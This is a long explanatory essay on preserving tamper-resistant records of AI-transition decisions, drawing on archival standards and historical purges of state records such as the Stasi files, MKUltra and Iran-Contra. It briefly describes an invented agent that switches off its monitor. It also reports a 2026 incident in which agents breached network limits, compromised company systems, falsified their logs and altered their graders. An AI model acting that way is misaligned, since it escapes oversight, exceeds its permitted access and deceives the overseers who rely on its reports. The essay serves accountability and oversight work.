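# Keeping tamper-resistant records of the AI transition for future accountability

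## What makes a record trustworthy, and which AI decisions need one

A record is information that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. Minutes, test results, emails and computer logs can be records. People use them to find out later who made a decision and what that person knew at the time. Such questions will come up often about the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over a large share of economic, scientific and governmental work. Companies are choosing which models to train and release, governments are choosing what to permit, and both have begun to hand some decisions to AI systems. Courts, inquiries and historians will have to judge these choices from whatever evidence remains.

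The people who hold that evidence sometimes have reasons to destroy it or alter it in their favor. Tamper-resistant records address this by combining technical, legal and institutional means to make records hard to change or destroy unnoticed. Tamper-evidence is a weaker property, because someone can still change a tamper-evident record, but a later reader can detect the change. Neither property makes the content true.

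### A board, a model and eight documents

Take an invented company that wants to release a new model. Its safety team runs the model as an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages over many steps, and tests whether it will switch off the software that monitors it. In some runs it does. The head of the team thinks the test was too artificial for this to matter. One researcher thinks the test understated the danger. The board meets, hears that there is a dispute, and approves the release. Eight documents remain:

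1. the safety team's test report
2. the researcher's dissenting memo
3. a transcript of the board meeting, from automatic transcription software
4. a one-page AI summary of the meeting
5. the board minutes, which the company secretary drafts and the directors approve a month later
6. a chat thread among executives from the night before the meeting
7. the company's notice of the release to the government
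8. the AI agent's log of its own actions during the test

Suppose the model later does serious harm, and an investigator wants to know whether the directors understood the researcher's objection when they voted.

### Authenticity, reliability and integrity

Archivists assess a record's authenticity, reliability and integrity separately. The international standard for records management, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), calls a record authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, that the stated author made or sent it, and that this happened at the stated time. A record is reliable if readers can trust its content as a full and accurate account of the facts. The UN Archives glossary defines integrity as the "quality of being complete and unaltered".

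The minutes can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the secretary wrote that the directors "considered all safety concerns" when nobody had shown them the memo. If the secretary wrote the minutes on the date they bear and nobody has changed them since, they are authentic and their integrity is sound, but they are unreliable on the one point the investigator cares about. If the secretary instead described the discussion accurately but the only surviving copy lacks its third page, the remaining pages are authentic and reliable, but the record has lost its integrity. And if an accurate account of the meeting turns up as an unsigned text file on an old laptop, every sentence in it may be true, but its authenticity is in doubt because nobody can show that it is the minutes.

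In *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti (2001) explains why a record can pass one test and fail another. She writes that reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how much control the organisation had over its making, including whether the author had the authority and capacity to issue it. Authenticity depends on how people then transmitted, preserved and held it. A custodian, the person or body that holds a record and controls access to it, can therefore protect or ruin its authenticity, but cannot add reliability that was missing at the start. ISO accordingly calls for records to be made at the time of the event or soon after, by people with direct knowledge or by systems in routine use. The transcript meets the timing requirement better than minutes that the directors approved a month later.

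The Society of American Archivists quotes a definition of integrity under which a record can differ from how it was when created, as long as it is "complete and uncorrupted in all its essential respects". Digital records could hardly meet a stricter standard, because archivists have to keep moving them to new formats, and Duranti notes that each move loses something. The dissenting memo would keep its integrity if its typeface changed, but not if it lost its table of failed runs.

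### Origin, custody and the choice of what to keep

Provenance is the documented origin of a record and of the body of records it belongs to. The *provenance* entry in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, cites the rule that archivists keep records of different origins apart to preserve their context. In the invented case, a copy of the memo in the safety team's files shows that the researcher wrote it, and a copy in the folder that went to the directors suggests that they received it. If a clerk later merges the two folders under "model release", the evidence about the directors will be lost, even though the memo's text is intact.

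The chain of custody is the unbroken account of who has held a record since its creation. Duranti argues that audit trails and encryption help detect tampering only while a record stays in the system where it began, and she considers an uninterrupted line of custody the most secure basis for proving authenticity over the long term. Once the organisation no longer needs the records for its own business, she would have a neutral party with no stake in their content carry out and certify any further conversion. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can now expose a change even after the file has moved between systems, but it doesn't show who held the file or whether its author was honest. Custody is sometimes interrupted, and the US National Archives catalogue has a *Custodial History Note* field in which archivists describe changes of ownership and gaps in government custody that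 may affect how a reader should interpret the material.

No organisation keeps everything. Deciding which records to keep is called appraisal, and a retention schedule is an approved rule for how long a type of record must be kept before anyone may destroy it. According to the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*, US federal agencies may not dispose of records without the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who grants it through such schedules. Each schedule marks records as permanent, for transfer to the National Archives, or temporary, for eventual destruction by the agency. Archival Outlook (2020) reported that the government typically makes less than 5 percent of its records permanent, though agencies often keep the rest for decades and may not destroy what a lawsuit or an information request requires. Most destruction of records is therefore lawful and routine,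 so an investigator who finds the executives' chat thread gone has to ask whether a schedule allowed its deletion, who approved that schedule, and when.

### The decisions at stake

The board's vote is the visible decision in the example, but perhaps not the most important one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The record has to cover the earlier ones that made the release inevitable, including which training environments the developer filtered, which evaluations it ran, and which incidents it classed as minor. Each kind of decision leaves its own evidence, usually held by several parties.

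| Decision | Evidence it leaves | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Choices of data and training environments, training logs, budget approvals | The developer; its computing supplier |
| Testing it | Test designs, transcripts of runs, reports, objections | The developer; outside evaluators |
| Releasing it | Board papers, minutes, messages | The developer; directors and executives, on their own devices |
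| Restricting or withdrawing it | Complaints, usage data, legal advice, official orders | The developer; the government body behind an order; large customers |
| Responding to an incident | Monitoring data, agents' logs, engineers' messages | The developer; any outside victim |
| Government approval | The company's notice, officials' assessments, correspondence | The government agency; the company, for its own side |
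| Delegating decisions to AI | Instructions, permissions, logs, outputs | The organisation using the system; its suppliers |

The developer holds much of this evidence and often has the most to lose from its disclosure. Delegated decisions spread it across more parties. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In-house staff helped design the system in 65 percent of cases, and contractors or consultants did in 41 percent. Another business was among the system's operators, according to 39 percent of respondents. The paper also distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as the agent's log, and records *about* it, such as the test report. An investigator needs both, because the first shows what the system did and the second shows what people expected of it.

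An incident in 2026 shows why small decisions need records. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a UN scientific panel, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anyone who wants to explain those two months needs the engineers' messages from May, which would have looked trivial to someone deleting old records in June. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its own evaluations, it was able to scan roughly 141,000 of them after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found three similar incidents and later a fourth.

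The record of a decision needs to explain how it was reached. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations tend to keep the inputs and the outcome, and less often the step between. He proposes ten questions that the record of a disputed decision must let a reader answer. For the board's approval, they are roughly these. What did the managers assert about the model, and why was the matter still open? What material did the directors have, who decided, and under what rule? What exactly did they permit and for how long, what did the approval *not* establish, and what has to stay true for it to hold? Could someone re-derive the decision from the same material? Where could an objector challenge it? Brandes defends each question by arguing that if it alone goes unanswered, a reader can no longer do at least one of four things: explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive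 it or challenge it.

Published records often fall short of this. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The official database has no field for four of the ten questions, including why the matter was unsettled and how to challenge the outcome, and only two statements addressed any of those four in their free text. This count is approximate because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. Even complete answers may be false. Software can confirm that every field is filled and that the dates agree, but a check that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. That requires outside evidence, such as the cited documents or a second record by someone the decider does not control. In the invented case, the researcher's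 memo is that second record, provided the investigator can also show who received it.

### Six ways a record fails

Sometimes nobody makes the record. The executives could have settled the release by telephone and left the board to ratify it in a sentence. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of 100 respondents had seen employees push back against record-keeping or try to evade it. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in ordinary business sectors, most with five years' experience or less. The rate at AI developers could therefore be quite different, though the temptation to avoid record-keeping is presumably no weaker there.

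Other records are created but later destroyed, either by people or automatically. Chat tools can delete messages on a timer, and Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* cites US Cabinet officials discussing military plans on Signal and the British prime minister's reported use of disappearing WhatsApp messages. Neglect can also destroy records. Duranti describes archivists in Koblenz trying to rescue thousands of computer files from the former East Germany that were stored on decaying, obsolete media, without the documentation or software codes needed to read them.

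A sealed record survives, but its custodian will not let the reader see it. The custodian may have good reason, for example if the record contains personal data, trade secrets or details of how to misuse a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that custodians should be allowed to keep the content of a decision record secret, but never its existence. Under that rule, an investigator would at least know that a dissenting memo existed and could ask for it.

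Alteration is harder to notice than destruction because there is still a record to read. One of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described people changing data en masse to fit their performance targets, then reverting the changes after the audit. The digital-rights group EFF points out that publishers sometimes edit or remove news articles without notice, and that a copy at the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, is often the only trace. Even unproven suspicions of tampering can undermine trust in a record. In 1996 a Canadian commission of inquiry into the army's deployment to Somalia asked for the logs of the National Defence Operation Centre, a database of message traffic from forces abroad. It found empty entries, missing serial numbers and duplicate serial numbers. Duranti recounts that investigators could not show that anyone had tampered with the logs, but could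 not rule it out either, because the centre had no standard procedure for the log, no working security and no audits, and staff tended to bypass the system. The commissioners concluded that neither they nor future researchers could rely on the logs.

A forged record is false from the start, and language models have made plausible forgeries easy to produce. *TimeCapsule* (2026) tested experts on genuine Victorian passages mixed with generated ones. One expert caught every generated passage. Another took 40 percent of them for genuine, accepting one because it was "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". The experts also judged genuine passages to be machine-made 45 percent of the time. The study is small and concerns literary style, where a reader has no custody trail to check. But mistaking genuine documents for generated ones deserves as much attention as the reverse, because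 a director who did read a memo can now claim that someone generated it afterwards.

Finally, a record can be buried in so much other material that no one finds it. In 2024 the US National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection, according to Scientific American, and people who file Freedom of Information Act requests may wait years, in some cases over a decade, for a complete response. For this reason, ISO lists "useability" alongside authenticity, reliability and integrity. A company can withhold nothing from an inquiry and still hide a memo by handing it over among ten million files under an uninformative name.

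### Who will read the records

The eight documents matter differently to different readers. A court wants proof about a particular act. The Society of American Archivists notes in its dictionary entry on *authenticity* that US rules of evidence presume a record authentic if an organisation made it in the regular practice of its business and there is no overt reason to distrust it. The minutes fit that description better than somebody's private screenshot of the chat thread. Courts reviewing a government agency judge it on the reasons it gave when it acted. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. If officials approve the model and write their assessment only after the harm, the assessment will count for little.

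Legislatures care more about whether the rules worked than about a single vote, and they need answers while they can still change the law. The notice to government matters most to them. They would compare it with the test report and want both documents from every other developer. A truth commission, a temporary official body that investigates and reports on past abuses, looks for patterns across many institutions. Some of these no longer exist or don't want to cooperate, so the commission depends on files that nobody thought to destroy. Historians come last and want the most context, including drafts and papers that seemed unimportant. Thorsten Ries of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American that file fragments and automatic backups can reveal how a document came together. A retention schedule that meets the courts' needs could still allow all of this material to be discarded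 before historians ask for it.

### What AI changes

AI systems now write some records, including the transcript, the summary and the agent's log among the eight documents. ISO already allows software to count as an "agent" in record-keeping if it routinely performs records processes, and it accepts records from systems routinely used to conduct a transaction. The second rule suits a payment system, because its entry is part of the payment. An AI summary is more like a witness's notes on a meeting, and routine use does not make it accurate. An agent's log has a different weakness, which is that the agent may falsify it. During the OpenAI incident, agents falsified their own activity logs and altered the software that graded them. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the system watching an agent, never the agent itself, should write the log.

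AI also sorts and searches what people have kept. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes assistants that already answer the public's questions about the holdings of the European Parliament Archives and the Luxembourg National Library. Such tools may find a memo that a keyword search would miss, but their errors may also hide it. To help later readers judge the results, *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) calls for archivists to keep paradata, which is documentation of how someone made, described or found a record, including any AI tool involved. For the summary of the board meeting, paradata would include at least the model and version, the instruction it received, and whether a person corrected the result.

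When an AI system makes the decision itself, there may be no reasons to put on record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 article on AI in government, says that the reasons, if they exist anywhere, are in "activation patterns that humans are presently unable to interpret", and argues that accountability then requires a new form of record. That record may have to include the system itself. A historian can reread a test report in forty years, but can rerun a disputed test only if someone has kept the model weights (the numbers learned in training that, together with the software that runs them, make up the model). Developers routinely retire models that outsiders could use only over the internet, and the essay *AI model history is being lost* warns that researchers are already losing the ability to go back to them.

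## State records that were destroyed, and what survived

Inquiries have reconstructed some government purges of records in detail. The six cases below run from the end of the British Empire to 2005. The important facts in each are what officials destroyed, who ordered it, what legal cover they had, how outsiders found out, and what survived and why.

### South Africa, 1991–1996

In the last years of apartheid, the South African security services destroyed most of their own files. According to *The Destruction of Records*, by South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the civilian intelligence agency, destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm over six to eight months in 1993. The security police had begun a year earlier, when a March 1992 instruction told their offices to destroy all operational records, on paper, microfilm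 and computer, along with any documentation showing that the records had existed.

The commission never established who issued the police instruction, which was apparently verbal. The NIS programme came from the agency's top management. Their internal guidelines became the basis for rules that the Cabinet approved for the whole government on 2 June 1993. In July the government's Security Secretariat advised every department to destroy most classified documents it had received from elsewhere.

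The Archives Act of 1962 made it a crime to destroy a state record without authorisation, but its definition of "archives" left out documents that "from their nature" required other handling. In 1991 it emerged that the NIS had destroyed the recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P.W. Botha. State lawyers then argued in two opinions that sensitive documents were by nature not archives, and that sound recordings were not archives because nobody had written them. Under these opinions, any state body could destroy whatever it considered sensitive without consulting an archivist. Brian Currin of Lawyers for Human Rights went to court, and in September 1993 the government agreed that classification alone did not exempt a record from the Act. By November a new state opinion had revived the exemption.

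Currin learned of the Secretariat's advice through a leak. Junior staff at the State Archives Service had pressed their director to intervene, and when he did not, one of them reportedly passed the circular to the press and then to Currin. The full extent of the destruction emerged only after 1995, when the commission sent teams of its own staff, archivists and agency representatives to inspect the security services' premises.

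Much of what the teams found had survived because someone disobeyed. Eleven police offices had kept some of their operational files, and three had kept lists of the files they sent away for destruction. The teams also located eleven backup tapes of the police database, seven of them readable. The army's archives still held 54 boxes from the national security management system, a network of committees that coordinated repression, because someone had set them aside for an inquest. The Justice Department's security directorate ignored the 1993 instructions, and its case files back to 1949 were intact. More worryingly, the prison service, which had an excellent record of cooperation with the archivists, took the circular for an order from a higher authority. It destroyed a large volume of classified records and filled in the proper certificates for them, but it kept the files of political prisoners,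 including Mandela's.

Accounts of what happened to the management system's papers still conflict. Johan Mostert, who headed the Secretariat in 1993, swore that the NIS had kept a full set. The set that reached the archives had large gaps, which a former official attributed to routine destruction throughout the 1980s.

### East Germany, 1989–1990

As the East German regime collapsed, officers of its secret police, the Stasi, shredded, pulped and burned files. They tore up others by hand and stuffed them into bags to be destroyed later. Nobody has established how much was destroyed in total. *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, an account by Germany's federal archives (the Bundesarchiv), puts the torn material at about 16,000 bags and 40 to 55 million pages. (It also gives a figure of 2,500 to 3,500 "fragments" per bag, but this matches the total only if the fragments are pages.) The foreign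 intelligence branch was especially thorough. Müller-Enbergs (2005), in *Über die Kunst, DDR-Spione zu enttarnen*, reports that only one in six of its more than 63,000 case files still exists.

The minister, Erich Mielke, issued the order on 6 November 1989, under a title about "reducing" the stock of service regulations in local offices. According to Stasi Mediathek's *Weisung des Ministers zur Aktenreduzierung in den Kreis- und Objektdienststellen*, he wanted most of the regulations destroyed on the spot, and files on informers and victims moved to regional headquarters if the offices came under threat. Many local offices destroyed the personal files too.

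A month later, the government gave the destruction legal cover by appealing to privacy. On 7 December the new prime minister, Hans Modrow, and a state secretary, Walter Halbritter, wrote to the government's regional representatives. In the letter, reproduced in Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben von Modrow und Staatsekretär Halbritter an die Beauftragten des Ministerrates*, they condemned the Stasi for collecting information without justification and therefore called for the immediate, supervised destruction of the documents. The government withdrew the letter the next day. In the first half of 1990, however, the interim government and the Round Table, where the old parties negotiated with the opposition, approved further destruction, including that of the foreign intelligence records. In at least one case, the privacy argument was more than a pretext. The Bundesarchiv considers that destroying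 a card index of people's border crossings was in keeping with accepted data protection rules.

Outsiders discovered the destruction when, after rumours of burning, citizens occupied regional and local Stasi offices on 4 and 5 December and demanded to inspect the boilers, the ash bins and the officers' car boots and briefcases. The occupations gradually stopped the destruction, so bags of torn pages survived. The Stasi had torn these pages by hand because it had burned out the motors of its shredding machines, according to The World's *Recovering East German Stasi Documents* (2013). The shredded paper was beyond repair, and the new records office destroyed several thousand bags of it in 1991.

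Reassembling the torn pages has been very slow. The Bundesarchiv (2025) reported that by June 2025 archivists had put together about 1.73 million sheets by hand, from roughly 600 containers. They completed some 23,000 of these in the last two years, and at that rate the rest would take well over a thousand years. Software from a Fraunhofer institute reassembled about 91,000 pages from 23 bags and cost around 6.5 million euros, but it could not process pages in bulk. The government cancelled the contract in January 2023 and has not budgeted for a successor. MOZ's *Stasi-Unterlagen*, a newspaper article from September 2026, describes the electronic work as still stalled. The recovered pages have nevertheless confirmed the identities of informers and helped victims with rehabilitation claims. For foreign intelligence, researchers rely on copies of the card index that the CIA had obtained. They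 may be able to use these to identify most of the roughly 6,000 agents in West Germany, though most of the files themselves are gone.

### The CIA's MKUltra files, 1973

MKUltra was an umbrella project through which the CIA funded research on drugs and behaviour control from 1953 to 1964. In some experiments, CIA agents gave people LSD without their knowledge. In January 1973, Sidney Gottlieb, who had run the project, suggested destroying its files, and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, agreed. Both men were about to leave the agency. According to testimony reprinted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), Helms wanted to spare the project's outside helpers "follow-up or questions, embarrassment, if you will". At a later hearing, recorded in the US Senate's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA* (1977),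 a senator said Helms had given his approval in 1972 and that the records of the successor project, MKSEARCH, had also been destroyed.

Helms and Gottlieb had little legal justification for destroying the records. The Senate's investigators cited the destruction as a prominent example of a director waiving the agency's normal procedures. Nobody knows how much they destroyed, partly because the project had written little down. The CIA's inspector general noted in 1963 that the practice was to keep no records of how tests were planned and approved.

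Investigators learned of the destruction in 1975 and assumed that only the inspector general's report had survived. The National Security Archive (2024) recounts that John Marks, a former State Department official, had filed the first freedom of information requests on the subject. In 1977 a CIA employee handling such requests went through every list of the responsible branch's retired records, including its budget section's, and found seven boxes. Financial papers on sensitive projects normally stayed in the project file, but the budget section had sent these to a storage centre outside Washington in 1970, for reasons the CIA never discovered. Gottlieb therefore missed them in 1973, as did the agency's searchers in 1975.

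The boxes held mostly vouchers, accounts and approvals for payment. The CIA used them to identify 149 subprojects, at least six of which had involved tests on unwitting people. The number of institutions known to have taken part rose from just over 30 to 86. The papers contained few progress reports, and the agency could not work out the purpose of three subprojects.

### The CIA's interrogation tapes, 2005

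In November 2005, CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations at a secret prison in Thailand. Ninety showed Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect whom the agency had waterboarded in 2002, and two showed another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Jose Rodriguez, the head of the clandestine service, gave the order a week after the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was running secret prisons. Senior lawyers at the agency and the White House had earlier advised against it. Rodriguez had asked two other CIA lawyers whether he had the authority to destroy the tapes and whether any law required him to keep them, and he took their answers as sufficient. The CIA could also argue that the tapes duplicated the written cables from the prison, because one of its lawyers had compared the two in 2002 and found the cables accurate.

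The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, admitted the destruction in December 2007, when the *New York Times* was about to report it. The figure of 92 became public only in March 2009, through a freedom of information lawsuit. A special prosecutor investigated and brought no charges over the destruction.

The cables survived, along with the notes of inspectors who had watched the tapes in 2003. The inspectors had found eleven blank tapes and a 21-hour gap that covered two waterboarding sessions, so the tapes were incomplete well before anyone destroyed them. The cables are a poor substitute for the tapes on the most important question, what the interrogators did, because the interrogators and their colleagues wrote them.

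### Britain's colonial files, from the 1950s to 2011

As Britain's colonies approached independence, British officials separated the files that the new governments could inherit from those they were never to see. They burned many of the withheld files and shipped others to Britain. The best known of several names for the practice is "Operation Legacy". In 1961 the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, issued guidance on what to withhold, including anything that might embarrass the British government, its police or its informers. Other instructions covered how to burn papers and allowed officials to sink them at sea in weighted crates. There is no reliable total of the files they destroyed.

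The Foreign Office treated the shipped files as the papers of former colonial governments, and so as outside the Public Records Act of 1958, which would have required it to review them for release. Kenya asked for its papers back in 1967 and Britain refused. The files came to light in 2011 because elderly Kenyans were suing the British government over torture during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. The historian David Anderson, a witness for the claimants, pointed to evidence that about 300 boxes had left Kenya before independence, and the Foreign Office then found them at Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire.

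The department first said there were about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies, but the total had reached about 20,000 by the time it finished transferring them to the National Archives in 2013. The files included instructions for destroying records and certificates that officials had completed after burning papers. In 2012, half a century after the events, the High Court allowed the Kenyans' claims to go to trial, partly because so much documentation existed. The government settled with 5,228 claimants the following year for £19.9 million.

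The Foreign Office stored the files for decades and some of its staff knew where they were, so their survival owed little to chance. For Kenya, they were in effect a sealed archive whose existence nobody would admit.

### The Iran–Contra emails, 1986–1993

In the Iran–Contra affair, members of President Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. When the scheme started to become public in November 1986, Oliver North of the National Security Council staff shredded papers and deleted more than 700 emails. His superior, the national security adviser John Poindexter, deleted about 5,000. Neither had an order from a superior or any legal justification at the time.

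The deleted emails were recovered within weeks from backup tapes of the White House system. Technical staff normally recorded over these tapes in rotation, but they set aside the ones from late November. Investigators printed the messages and used them in the official inquiry of February 1987. North later testified that he and his colleagues had wrongly believed that deleted messages were gone for good.

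The outgoing administration then nearly destroyed the tapes too. It planned to clear the system at the end of Reagan's term in January 1989, arguing that emails were not records unless someone had printed and filed them. Scott Armstrong, a former journalist, sued on the last full day of the presidency and obtained an order that stopped the erasure. The litigation, which also raised questions under the Presidential Records Act, continued into the next two administrations. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a printout could not replace the electronic message, because it might omit who had received the message and when. Those details would matter most to anyone trying to prove that the directors in the invented case had received the researcher's memo.

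### Timing, cover and accident

In most of these cases, the destruction peaked shortly before someone else was due to take over the files. South African officials wrote in a draft memorandum that they wanted to keep Cabinet papers "out of the hands of future co-governors". Events other than elections and independence also triggered destruction. Gottlieb and Helms were retiring, North and Poindexter expected investigators, and Rodriguez acted after a newspaper story. In each case, officials expected to lose control over who could see the records.

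A change of government does not always stop the destruction of records. South Africa's reorganised intelligence agency kept destroying files inherited from the former homelands, the nominally self-governing territories of the apartheid era, until November 1996, two and a half years after the 1994 election and in defiance of two official moratoria. Most of the staff had stayed on and kept their old habits. The purge of the early 1990s also grew out of earlier practice. The National Intelligence Service had been discarding records without archival approval since at least 1982, and the army since at least 1971.

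Except in 1986, when there was no time, the officials usually argued that the duty to keep records did not cover the material, rather than claiming a right to destroy evidence. They said that sensitive papers were not archives, Stasi files were unlawfully held personal data, interrogation tapes were duplicates, and emails were not records. Some of these arguments had merit, which is why they worked. The South African guidelines of 1993 were explicitly not meant to protect anyone from "mere political embarrassment", but the NIS's internal list of material to destroy included information that could embarrass the service or the government. An investigator who finds a gap therefore cannot rely on the rule that permitted it, and has to check what the people behind that rule were writing to each other at the time. A certificate of destruction is weak evidence of good faith, as the South African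 prison service's certificates show.

Attempts to destroy records failed most often when copies had been kept for some other purpose. Gottlieb looked for MKUltra papers where they were supposed to be, but the finance section had sent its own elsewhere. Backup tapes were kept so that a computer could recover from a fault, and the army's 54 boxes were kept because of an inquest. The Guatemalan police archive, which human rights officials came upon in 2005, is a far larger find of the same sort. Records are more likely to survive when more offices hold copies, because an order to destroy them has to reach more people and all of them have to obey it. The same reasoning supports copying records deliberately.

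Records that survive by accident tend to be lopsided. Vouchers, card indexes and lists of files outlast the files because the people destroying the files consider these records harmless or don't know about them. They can show that a project existed, who paid for it and who took part, but they rarely show what a decision-maker had read. If the only trace of the disputed safety test were an invoice for computing time, an investigator could prove that the company had run the test, but not that any director understood the result.

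### The purges nobody knows about

Something survived in all six cases because a purge that left no documents and no witnesses could not appear in this list. A historian would find 10 cases whether officials attempted 12 purges and 2 succeeded completely, or attempted 100 and 90 succeeded completely. Each case would have its surviving box or backup tape, so the historian might conclude that the truth usually comes out. The six cases show how destruction can fail, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.

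The commission faced the same difficulty. It asked how it could tell that a record had ever existed if someone had destroyed it "together with all documentation that pointed to its existence", as the security police's 1992 instruction had demanded. It also chose which agencies to examine partly by the number of allegations against them, so its results describe places where people already suspected something. It left out the homelands, state-owned companies and private business.

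South Africa offers one indication of how well quiet destruction can work. Between 1960 and 1989 the State Archives Service, which had wide legal powers, investigated numerous reports of missing or destroyed records. It attributed most of them to fire, flood or negligence and found no deliberate attempt to destroy evidence. During much of that time the security services were routinely destroying classified files under guidelines that the archivists did not learn about until 1991. The NIS secretly funded the KwaZulu homeland's intelligence service from 1986 to 1991, and as far as the investigators could tell, none of that service's records survive. They knew of it through the testimony of former operatives and might otherwise have had nothing to report.

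The timing of the known cases may be misleading. A new government has both the motive and the access to investigate its predecessor, so purges before a handover are the most likely to come to light. There is still good reason to think that destruction peaks before handovers, because the South African investigators compared periods within one agency and found that the NIS destroyed far more in 1993 than before. But the less noticeable destruction of the preceding decade may be as great a loss to historians, and it is harder to measure.

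The best remedy is for someone else to hold an index of the records, so that researchers can work out what proportion is missing. This is how the loss of five in six East German foreign intelligence files became known. Even a large gap may go unnoticed if there is no independent index.

### From filing cabinets to company servers

The same motive and timing apply to an AI company, though the triggers differ. A company faces no election, but it can expect a lawsuit, an official investigation, a takeover or the departure of the executives who made a decision. It can also use the same methods of legal cover. It can usually shorten its retention schedule without asking an archivist. It can also point to privacy law, which often does require it to delete personal data, so Modrow's 1989 argument would sound quite reasonable coming from a company's lawyer today.

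Some records of the AI transition could also survive by accident, because digital records often leave unintended copies in recipients' mailboxes, on personal phones and in suppliers' systems. In the invented case, the executives might delete their chat thread but forget that one of them had forwarded part of it to an outside adviser. The company's notice of the release would survive in a government file even if the company's own copy were lost or destroyed.

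But several of the obstacles that saved state records were physical. Destroying forty-four tons of paper takes lorries, a furnace and people who may talk, and citizens in 1989 could check for ash. A company can delete the equivalent in minutes with a few commands. If it has encrypted its files and backups under one key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once, leaving no torn pages to piece together. As early as 1991, NIS guidelines called for keeping sensitive material on microfilm or in electronic form, partly because it was easier to destroy quickly. A competent engineer would also not repeat North's mistake, since backups today often expire on an automatic schedule and someone has to intervene to save them.

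The other large difference is who owns the records. When South Africa's last apartheid government asked whether it could keep its Cabinet minutes after the election, its own lawyers told it that the papers belonged to the state. The minutes went to the archives, though under a ten-year embargo. A company owns its minutes, so whoever buys the company gets them along with the legal liability they may prove, and has much less reason than a new government to open them. If the company in the example were sold a year after the release, the researcher's memo could pass to new owners who would lose money if anyone read it.

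## Truth commissions and sealed files

The investigators who traced South Africa's destroyed files worked for a truth commission. A truth commission builds its own archive from whatever official papers it can get and the testimony of people who were there. The commission then shuts down, and someone has to decide who may read the archive.

### How a commission builds its record

OHCHR's *Truth commissions* (2006), a guide from the UN human rights office, draws on the experience of more than 30 commissions. A law or presidential decree sets the period a commission will examine, how long it will run (ideally one and a half to two and a half years) and its powers. A commission must at least be able to interview anyone with relevant information, visit sites and obtain the cooperation of public authorities. Increasingly, commissions can also subpoena witnesses and search for and seize material,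 with penalties for anyone who knowingly gives them false information. They may grant a witness "use immunity", which stops prosecutors from using that testimony against the witness but lets them bring a case on other evidence.

Most of a commission's information comes from statements that trained staff take from victims and witnesses, one at a time and in private. Staff typically collect between 7,000 and 20,000 statements over several months or a year, and coders turn them into database entries. A single statement may describe two arrests and a killing with different victims, so each entry has to record who did what to whom, where and when. Analysts can then look for patterns, such as one unit's name recurring across a province, and may be able to estimate the total number of victims.

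Commissions don't have time to investigate every case, so they pick representative ones and check them against documents and other witnesses. They often accept a general finding if it is more likely true than not, but they usually ask for stronger evidence before naming a perpetrator. Anyone they plan to name should also have a chance to respond. In South Africa, people the commission intended to name sued it, and the courts imposed stricter procedures.

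A truth commission must decide what confidentiality it can promise before it takes its first statement. Insiders who can explain how a system worked often insist on strict secrecy, and perpetrators are unlikely to confess if the commission will pass their statements to prosecutors who can charge them. But prosecutors may be able to subpoena the files, and a promise of confidentiality without legal backing may not stop them. OHCHR suggests writing the protection into the commission's founding terms.

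A truth commission publishes its report, hands over its files and dissolves. OHCHR advises planning for this early, for example by having statement-takers ask each witness whether the public may later read the statement. It also suggests that some commissions keep copies abroad. A later OHCHR guide to archives calls for preserving these records and making them available to future users, but witnesses may have agreed to more limited access.

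### What the UN principles require

The main international standard is a set of 38 principles against impunity. Orentlicher (2005), in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*, revised them for the UN as guidelines for states. Five of them deal with archives:

14. States must preserve archives, and use technical measures and penalties to prevent anyone from removing, destroying, hiding or falsifying them.
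15. Victims and their relatives should have access so that they can claim their rights, and accused people so that they can defend themselves. Historians should have it too, subject to reasonable limits that protect privacy and safety. Officials may not use formal requirements as a means of censorship.
16. Courts and commissions of inquiry must have access. A government may refuse on grounds of national security only in exceptional circumstances, under a law, after showing that the restriction is necessary, and with independent judges able to review the refusal.
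17. People are entitled to know whether their names appear in state archives and to challenge what the files say. The archive must then produce the challenge whenever anyone asks for the original document.
18. A specific office should be responsible for each archive, and archivists should take special care over records of detention sites and other places of serious abuse. Other countries should help by sharing or returning relevant archives.

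Principle 16 also requires courts to respect promises of confidentiality made to witnesses. It does not settle what should happen when a judge wants a statement that a witness gave on condition that no judge would see it. The principles do not mention companies. Their definition of archives lists government agencies, police stations, prosecutors, courts and investigative bodies, which reflects the abuses they were written to address. The right of reply in principle 17 would easily apply to a company's files. If the researcher's memo in the invented case accused a manager of hiding failed runs, the manager's reply would be filed with it.

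### The Guatemalan police archive

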